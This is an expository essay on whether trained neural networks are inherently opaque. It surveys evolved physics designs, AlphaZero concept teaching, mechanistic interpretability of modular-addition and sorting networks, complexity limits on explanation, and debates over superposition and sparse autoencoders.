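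The two cases differ in how much remained unexplained after people had studied them. Urania searched inside a simulator, so its designs could exploit only effects that physicists had put into equations, and physicists could switch off any of these effects to see what it did. Thompson's search ran on a physical chip and could exploit effects that nobody had written down. Trained networks are more like the detectors in this respect. AlphaFold's calculations use only the numbers in its files, and researchers can change any of them, although the numbers aren't labelled as a detector's mirrors are.

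The opacity may also come less from the search than from how people score its results. Urania's programmers added a step that removes useless parts, and engineers could likewise reward a circuit for having separate modules or for working on several chips. Thompson planned to score circuits on about ten chips held at different temperatures. Such requirements may reduce performance somewhat. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit took up much less of the chip than a human design would, but an engineer who needs a thousand identical devices would probably prefer a larger circuit that works on all of them.

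### Krenn's worry

Krenn thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn thinks tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

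Urania's simplification step is an early tool of this kind, and it simplified three designs enough for people to work out the rest. A more capable tool might also propose what each part is for. Physicists would have to check the proposal, since a plausible explanation can be wrong, but they could test it as they tested the optical spring, by removing the supposed cause in simulation. This approach works only if the design has parts that do separate jobs. If every mirror affected every function, dividing the layout into parts would not make it easier to understand.

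### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Another possibility is to train people to understand the machine's solution as it is. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

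The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, meaning a weighted sum of them. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a weighted sum that was higher at every step of the chosen line, or lower for plans that prevent something. Suppose a layer has three numbers, 5, 2 and 1 in the chosen line and 3, 2 and 4 in the rejected one. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others gives 5 for the chosen line and 3 for the rejected one, which is enough to separate them. The method favours sums like this one, which use few of the layer's numbers.

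This produced many candidate concepts, and two filters removed most of them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

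The second filter is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem, because it compares how AlphaZero's network represents the two sets of games, not what human players know. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, then retreats the bishop to its natural square. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew this trick. They thought the new element might be a queen sacrifice several moves later, which works only because of the weakened pawns.

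Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives the scores without names:

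| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages imply that the first three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so the fourth player's improvement was one more correct answer. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. On the concept that includes the bishop trick, one player solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another concept, valuing space above material, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle afterwards.

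Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so the improvement is hard to interpret. The researchers say the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. The players may also have got used to the format, or learned only that the answer tends to be a move they would normally dismiss. A control group could have solved the same two sets but studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions in between. The researchers made this comparison for the student networks, which learned much less from random positions than from ones chosen to illustrate the concept. It would have been harder to arrange with grandmasters, who are few and busy.

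The players' comments are some evidence that they learned more than a habit of picking odd moves. They explained the purpose of several of AlphaZero's plans, and in the final test they sometimes mentioned its move but chose another. But Newsroom America reports that it is hard to judge how complete their understanding was, and that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Unlike a grandmaster, who can use an idea without being able to state it, a physicist has to explain her methods to colleagues.

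### Whether human limits make opacity inherent

Humphreys calls opacity essential when it comes from the limits of human minds, but the side-lit detector shows how easily an unfamiliar design can be mistaken for one beyond those limits. Its layout looked bizarre until physicists simplified it. After that, a few sentences about light waves were enough to explain the main idea, without following every beam.

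Some of AlphaZero's strength will never transfer to people, because it comes from examining far more continuations than a person can. Even after their lesson, the grandmasters missed 28 of the 52 puzzles. But scientists routinely leave calculation to machines. A physicist who understands the optical spring still needs the simulator to calculate the detector's sensitivity at 500 Hz, and this doesn't make the detector opaque to her in any troubling way. By de Regt's criterion, she understands the detector if she can say roughly what would happen if the mirrors were heavier.

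Human limits would be a good reason to think opacity is inherent if some solution had no shorter description that people could use, however long they worked on it. Thompson's circuit comes closest, but the engineers lacked a measurement of something in the silicon, which a larger memory would not have given them. The explained detectors and the teachable chess concepts are weak evidence against inherent opacity, because researchers selected both from much larger collections. The unexplained detector designs would be a fairer test, because they are public, every part has a name, and physicists can simulate any change to them. If physicists with good tools still can't explain most of these designs after years of trying, human limits will be a much more convincing explanation for opacity than they are now.

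## Modular addition: what a complete explanation of a small network takes

Krenn and colleagues explained three detector designs but had no measure of how complete their explanations were. Researchers who study small neural networks have tried to develop such measures, using tasks that are easy to solve without a network. If a network trained on such a task is still hard to explain, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason.

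One of the best-studied examples is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 113 hours. Their main network had 512 neurons and more than 220,000 weights, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 7 follows 6. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

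By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a clock with *P* hours, the number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P* and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. The network first looks up the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

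sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0.

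cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 on the clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 hours and *k* = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish reliably. The network instead uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2, because one hour is a large turn at most of these frequencies.

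Regular patterns in the weights could be a side effect of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues tested the account by changing the network. If the account is right, the answer depends on only ten quantities in the last layer of neurons, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. When the researchers deleted everything in that layer except these quantities, the loss fell by half. When they deleted only these quantities, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs seriously hurt performance, while removing any of the other 51 did not.

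They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy stayed the same.

This is strong evidence that the account describes how the network gets its answers. The account is not quite complete, because the remaining 79 neurons fit the formulas less well and the cosine formula leaves 5% of the variation in the network's output scores unexplained. The work also took a great deal of manual effort, even though modular addition is simple enough for a programmer to write in one line.

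### Clocks and pizzas

A network with almost the same design may add in another way. *The Clock and the Pizza*, published later in 2023, calls the method above the Clock algorithm and describes a second one, the Pizza algorithm. The paper reports that networks switch sharply between the two as their width and attention strength change. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and others do something more complicated.

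The Pizza algorithm adds the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their sines and cosines. For 8 and 6, the points add up to (−1.5, −0.87), which is at 210°, or 7 o'clock, halfway between 6 and 8. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 8 and 2, because their points add up to zero, which has no direction. A network can make up for this by using other frequencies, at which the same two numbers aren't opposite.

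Researchers therefore can't assume that an explanation of one network will apply to another that does the same task. But the two algorithms may be more alike than they look. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows that the disc of points in a pizza network is a flattened version of the doughnut-shaped surface that other networks form from the two angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for all these networks. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), circles also recur across studies of modular addition by many research groups. An explanation based on circles would cover many networks, even if one based on individual neurons might cover only one.

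The right level of description can also make an opaque network readable without any change to its weights. Networks can learn multiplication on a clock too, but they seemed to use every frequency instead of a few, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the wrong mathematical tool. On a clock with 7 hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (27 is 6 more than three full turns). Multiplying 2 by 6 can therefore be done by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 243, which is 5 on this clock. If researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, the weights again show a few clean frequencies, because the network turns multiplication into addition. The network had looked opaque because people were describing it with the wrong concepts, and Beisbart thinks this is partly true of learned models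 in general.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A critic of de Regt objected that just-so stories could pass for understanding. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that a just-so story would fail. They use an explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy, then measure the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees.

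The researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of cases right. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whichever gets the most. If the two largest numbers are 30 and 31, for example, 31 gets roughly three quarters of the attention.

A proof here is mostly a long calculation on the network's weights. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs and counts the mistakes, which requires no understanding of how the network works. Someone who does understand it can skip most of this work. Gross and colleagues proved that, for networks of this design, only inputs with at most three different numbers need checking, and they reduced the cases further by using the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. Shorter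 proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the fuller explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

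The last column counts the numbers that a proof must take from the network because the explanation doesn't supply them. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate description of the network guaranteed higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use this method to test any mechanistic explanation, however they arrived at it.

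The guarantee falls from 99.92% to 70.2% because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that these cause the largest possible error. Suppose that 100 parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the size of the total error will usually be around 10, but without proof that they are random, we have to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

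If they are right, even a correct account of what a network does won't fully explain why it works so reliably. But that may be a lot to ask of an explanation, since engineers understand bridges without proving that the flaws in the steel won't all line up.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a set of even smaller networks trained on simple tasks. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

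ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy that someone deduces from the weights without running examples. ARC adds up the explanation's surprises in bits, where one bit is a yes-or-no check that had an even chance of failing. Any accuracy the explanation doesn't account for also counts as surprise. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights.

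For the 10-parameter network in the table below, ARC checked the signs and sizes of weights (14 bits), which of two coefficients was larger in each of four regions of the input (4 bits), and whether two pairs of coefficients were equal to within one part in 2,048 (22 bits). These total 40 bits, plausibly about what training had to select for.

| Numbers in list | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a hand-built network | ARC's assessment |
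|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less fully understood |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | Partly understood |

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and ARC can say approximately what five of them do. One holds the largest input before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest input raises that maximum. After the inputs 0.3, 1.2, 0.5 and 1.9, they would hold about 1.2 and 0.7. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

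Readers have since made some progress in the LessWrong discussion *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One found a simple formula that closely fits four of the neurons. Another found that the network's memory follows a spiral over time and that the final layer reads the position from the angle. The second reader also found that switching off almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy. Someone asked in reply whether the account could be used to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, and by August 2026 the discussion had no complete answer.

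The 432-parameter network is harder to explain than the modular addition network, which has 220,000 weights, partly because ARC's standard is stricter. Nanda and colleagues showed which parts of their network produce its answers, but they did not calculate its accuracy from those parts. The modular addition network also repeats the same pattern across hundreds of neurons, so one formula describes many of them.

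ARC's results are evidence against one simple version of the claim that opacity is inherent. Finding the second-largest number in a list is easy, and the hand-built networks do it better than the trained ones. The hand-built network for lists of ten has 22 neurons, compared with 16 in the trained one, but people know what those neurons are for. An understandable network therefore exists for this task, but ordinary training didn't find it.

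ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to estimate the average output of a wide network with random weights without running it. For the same amount of computing, the estimate is more accurate than one made by running the network on examples. ARC has since launched a contest to improve on the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Random weights are easier to handle because their statistics are known in advance. ARC is still working on extending the method to trained networks.

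### Why finding the best explanation can be infeasible

Results from complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, suggest limits on how much better software could help researchers explain larger networks.

One way to explain a single output is to give a sufficient reason, which is a set of input features whose values guarantee that output whatever the other features are. Suppose a journal's software rejects every paper that has both more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. For such a paper, those two features are a sufficient reason for the rejection, and its topic and references don't matter. The whole input is always a sufficient reason too, so people usually want the smallest one.

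The obvious way to find it is to test every set of features. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ sets, because each feature is either in the set or not. The pneumonia data had 46 features, which gives about 70 trillion sets. Each test also has to try every combination of values for the features outside the set. If every feature had only two possible values, a set of 10 would require trying 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations. Testing all the sets would require 3⁴⁶ combinations, which would take a computer about 280,000 years at a billion a second. With 100 features, just listing the sets at that speed would take 40 trillion years.

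Counting the sets doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because there may be a shortcut. For a linear model there is one. Suppose a model outputs yes when

5*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2*x*₄ ≥ 4

and that the input is 1, 1, 1, 0, which gives a total of 9. Changing each feature would lower the total by 5, 3, 1 and 2 respectively. It is therefore enough to fix the features in order of their effect until the output can't change. With only *x*₁ fixed, the total could fall to 3, so the output could become no. With *x*₁ and *x*₂ fixed, it can't fall below 6, so these two are a smallest sufficient reason. Even with thousands of features, a computer can do this almost instantly.

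*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are for three kinds of model. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which no known method is fast in every case.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
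|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would change the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem but may need an impractically long time to find one. Even checking an answer may take that long if the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These statements rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

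Neural networks rank worst or joint worst on every question, which fits the common opinion that they are harder to interpret. But two of the questions are also hard for models that people consider readable. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. A doctor can follow a small decision tree without needing the smallest sufficient reason, so the table is better evidence about what software can do than about what people can understand.

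Explaining how a network works inside raises similar problems. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits. In a basic version, the task is to find a small set of neurons that reproduces the network's output for one input when everything else is switched off. The modular addition network has 512 neurons, which can form about 10¹⁵⁴ different sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version is NP-complete, or Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match the network on every input. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting a circuit that is only nearly the smallest, at least for several standard meanings of "nearly".

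Adolfi and colleagues did find an easier version of the problem, which is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Software can look for one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit may still include many useless neurons, and it may fail on other inputs. They think that popular circuit-finding programs mostly solve this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits these programs find often pass a few tests and then fail others. Newer programs, such as the one in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), search for circuits in language models with less computing, but a faster search doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit.

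### Description length and irreducible computation

Two other arguments for a limit don't depend on how hard it is to find an explanation. One comes from algorithmic information theory, which Kolmogorov helped to found in the 1960s. For any network, some shortest program reproduces its output for every input. Any explanation shorter than that program must omit some outputs or get them wrong, since otherwise it would itself be a shorter program. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations is similar, but this argument sets a minimum length for an exact explanation.

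That number can be far smaller than the size of the network. At 32 bits per weight, the modular addition network takes up about 7 million bits. A program of a few hundred bits can give the same answers by adding the two numbers and taking the remainder. The argument would rule out a short explanation only if the shortest program were long. No general method exists for finding the length of the shortest program, so nobody can tell from the size of a language model's file how short an explanation of it could be.

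What the explanation has to reproduce also matters. The modular addition network gives every possible answer a score with many decimal places, and explaining all those digits would probably take a long account that few people would want. An account with mistakes can sometimes be completed with a short list of exceptions. If a rule gave the wrong answer for 1% of the 12,769 pairs, listing the 128 exceptions and their correct answers would take about 1,900 bits. For a network that classifies photographs, the list could be too long to write down, and nobody would know which photographs belonged on it.

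The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a different argument, based on what he calls computational irreducibility. Wolfram studied very simple programs, such as one that starts with a row of cells containing a single 1 and repeatedly updates every cell:

new cell = 1 if exactly one of these is true: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1

The first rows are 1, then 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and looks random as it continues. Wolfram argues that for many such programs no shortcut exists, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run every step. In a 2024 essay, he applied this to machine learning, arguing that training assembles pieces of complicated computation that happen to do the job, much as a builder fits irregular stones into a wall. On this view, there need not be any explanation for why each piece has its shape.

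If a network were irreducible in this sense, a scientist couldn't calculate its exact outputs without doing about as much work as the network does. But De Regt's criterion requires only the qualitative consequences. A person can see that Wolfram's pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, even if they can't predict its middle column. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems contain such "pockets" of predictable behavior. The argument also applies to systems that involve no learning, such as the rule above, which a person wrote and can read in full.

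### How far the limits apply to trained networks

Complexity results describe the worst case. Mathematicians typically prove that a question about networks is hard by building networks that encode difficult logic puzzles, but training may seldom produce networks like these. Software often solves large practical examples of NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit questions into a form this software can handle. Nanda and colleagues didn't have to search through 10¹⁵⁴ sets of neurons, because repeating patterns in the weights showed them where to look.

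This reply depends on trained networks having patterns that people or programs can find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since circuit-finding programs often give unreliable results on real networks. AlgZoo seems to me a more serious problem for the optimistic view, because nobody designed the 432-parameter network to be difficult, and it is small enough to print on one page.

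However, people may not need exact explanations. The three-number proof by Gross and colleagues guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about a four-millionth of the arithmetic needed to run the network on every input. For the modular addition network, keeping only the parts that the explanation covers reduced the loss, just as Newton's law predicted orbits better than the network it came from. Whether an approximate account is good enough depends on what it leaves out. Small random errors usually don't matter to a physicist, but a hospital can't ignore a rare group of patients whom the model gets badly wrong. ARC wants estimates deduced from the weights partly to find the probability of very rare outputs, which a few thousand test runs would probably miss.

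Training could also favour networks that are easier to explain. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they help fit the data. Their network first memorised the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the circular method gradually formed, although accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised answers, because the circular method did the same job with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to handle new pairs. Weight decay therefore helped replace a long list of memorised answers with a method that people can describe in three equations.

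Small weights don't always make a network readable, though. ARC also trained its networks with a little weight decay, and the 432-parameter one is still unexplained. Other researchers have since tried a more direct method, training language models in which most weights are exactly zero.

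## InceptionV1: whether its neurons were tangled or misread

Researchers trying to explain a large network have often started by asking what makes each single neuron respond. For years they studied InceptionV1 this way. It is a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neurons in its early layers were fairly easy to understand, but deeper neurons were increasingly hard to interpret, and almost none in the last layer had a recognisable meaning.

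In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons make a network harder to explain, because activity in the cat-and-car neuron alone doesn't show whether the network has detected a cat or a car. Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs.

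### How a layer could store more concepts than it has neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent cats, cars and violins. It can give each concept its own combination of outputs:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
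| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violin | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On graph paper, these are three arrows of equal length, 120° apart. A later neuron can check for a concept by multiplying each of the two outputs by that concept's corresponding number and adding the results. For a photograph of a cat, the outputs are 1 and 0, so the check gives 1 for cats and −0.5 for cars and violins. If the later neurons turn negative sums into zero, only the one checking for cats has a nonzero output.

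The scheme works badly when concepts occur together. A cat beside a car produces the outputs 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks give 0.5 for each, as if both were only half there. If the picture also contains a violin, the outputs cancel to zero. But most photographs contain only a few of the things a network can recognise, and a layer with hundreds of neurons has room for many arrows that are nearly at right angles and hardly interfere with each other.

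If networks work like this, studying single neurons is a poor way to find meaning. Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts. The network would have done just as well with cats and violins swapped, so which concepts share a neuron would be an accident of training.

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, though, and the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Suppose the layer has to represent only cats, as (0.71, 0.71), and cars, as (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 now gives 0.71 for either, so it is polysemantic. But the two arrows are at right angles, so a later layer can tell cats from cars perfectly, even when both are in the picture. The layer has as many neurons as concepts, but it spreads each concept across both neurons.

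### Separating the concepts with a second network

If concepts overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can study the network. Many tried to do this with sparse autoencoders, the kind of second network that Liu, Fan and colleagues used on the protein model ESMFold. An autoencoder takes a layer's outputs, *h*, and calculates

*f* = max(0, *E* × *h* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *D* × *f* + *c*

Here *f* is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than *h*, and *ĥ* is an attempt to rebuild *h* from them. Training sets the numbers in *E*, *b*, *D* and *c* to reduce

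loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* × (sum of the strengths in *f*)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. In the violin example, a successful autoencoder would learn three features, one for each arrow, and translate the outputs 1 and 0 into "cat, strength 1".

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and got features that were much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the features were a poor substitute for the network itself. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the numbers at one point in a language model with the best available autoencoder's reconstruction of them. By his estimate, the model then usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even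 a hundredth of the computing. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions worse still. Rudin similarly objected that post-hoc explanations are poor substitutes for the models they explain.

It is also hard to know whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, attribute this to how little researchers know about the true features of realistic networks. The penalty can itself produce false features. If cats and cars often appear in the same photographs, the autoencoder could add a fourth feature for the outputs 0.5 and 0.87. It could then describe such a photograph with one feature of strength 1 instead of two features of strength 1, which halves the penalty. Its dictionary would contain "cat with car", although the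 network has no separate arrow for that.

The features were also not always useful in practice. Simple classifiers trained on a network's raw numbers sometimes beat autoencoder features on tasks that included detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of the company Goodfire discuss why in the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*.

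### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

In October 2026 Cammarata, who worked on the original findings, changed his mind about them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that nobody needed to untangle InceptionV1, because weak tools and an imperfect design had made it look tangled. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in people believing that networks are readable.

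Feature visualisation starts with a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise one neuron's output. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur to its images whatever the neuron actually responded to, according to the journalist Gao Yunyi's Chinese-language account of the essay (高, 2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*). Cammarata's team kept the program closer to the activity that real photographs produce. They also looked at what lowered each neuron's output as well as what raised it.

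With these methods, the cat-and-car neuron looks like a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat all raise its value, while balls, wheels and round faces lower it. This explanation is better supported than a label made up to cover only cats and cars, because it also fits flames and fireboats, which were not part of the original puzzle. A further test would be to try the neuron on V shapes that ImageNet doesn't contain.

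Gao gives a similar explanation for the dog neurons, which reportedly respond to objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides. The team traced the car signal through these neurons and switched off connections to see what changed. A car seen from the front activates the neurons, and their output then goes to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

In 2020 Cammarata and Olah thought that the network was storing the car among the dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real image network was a mistake. That would leave much less reason to assume that superposition is common, though it wouldn't rule it out.

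### Retraining the network

The original InceptionV1 was still hard to read in its last layer. Cammarata blames its architecture, the way its layers are arranged and connected, for making the later layers "overflow". Engineers have since adopted better designs because they help the deep layers learn. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such changes, using the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He calls the retrained model the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

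He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He calls them "broadly legible" at every size but doesn't give a percentage for each.

Comparing networks of different sizes can help distinguish superposition from ordinary learning. If networks save space by overlapping unrelated concepts, a smaller network should have more neurons like the supposed cat-and-car one. Cammarata instead found that smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, mentions the essay's related findings that layers Cammarata restricted to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

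These comparisons seem to me more informative than the new readings of the two old examples. Someone could explain away a single neuron, but it's harder to explain why mixtures of unrelated features don't appear when the network has less capacity.

### How a neuron comes to have several jobs

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes this to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new jobs during training that are related to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", later responded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. They too had spread to related concepts rather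 than arbitrary ones.

Gao illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. But almost any two things can be linked in enough steps, and a critic could make up a similar chain for cats and violins. The hypothesis can still be tested, because if a neuron really grew this way, copies of the network saved during training should show the intermediate steps appearing before the last one. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A stronger test would have people use an early copy to predict what a neuron will respond to next.

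### The audit of a language model

The earlier evidence that individual neurons are hard to interpret was stronger for language models. In the small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Only 5,203 of the neurons, or 1.7%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

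Cammarata's new figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and they count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A neuron in a model of this kind multiplies two sums:

activation = SiLU(gate) × value

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the gate is 3 and the value is 2, the activation is about 5.7. With the same gate and a value of −2, it is about −5.7. If the gate is −3 and the value is 2, it is only about −0.3. A neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations are called its two poles, and they can signal different things.

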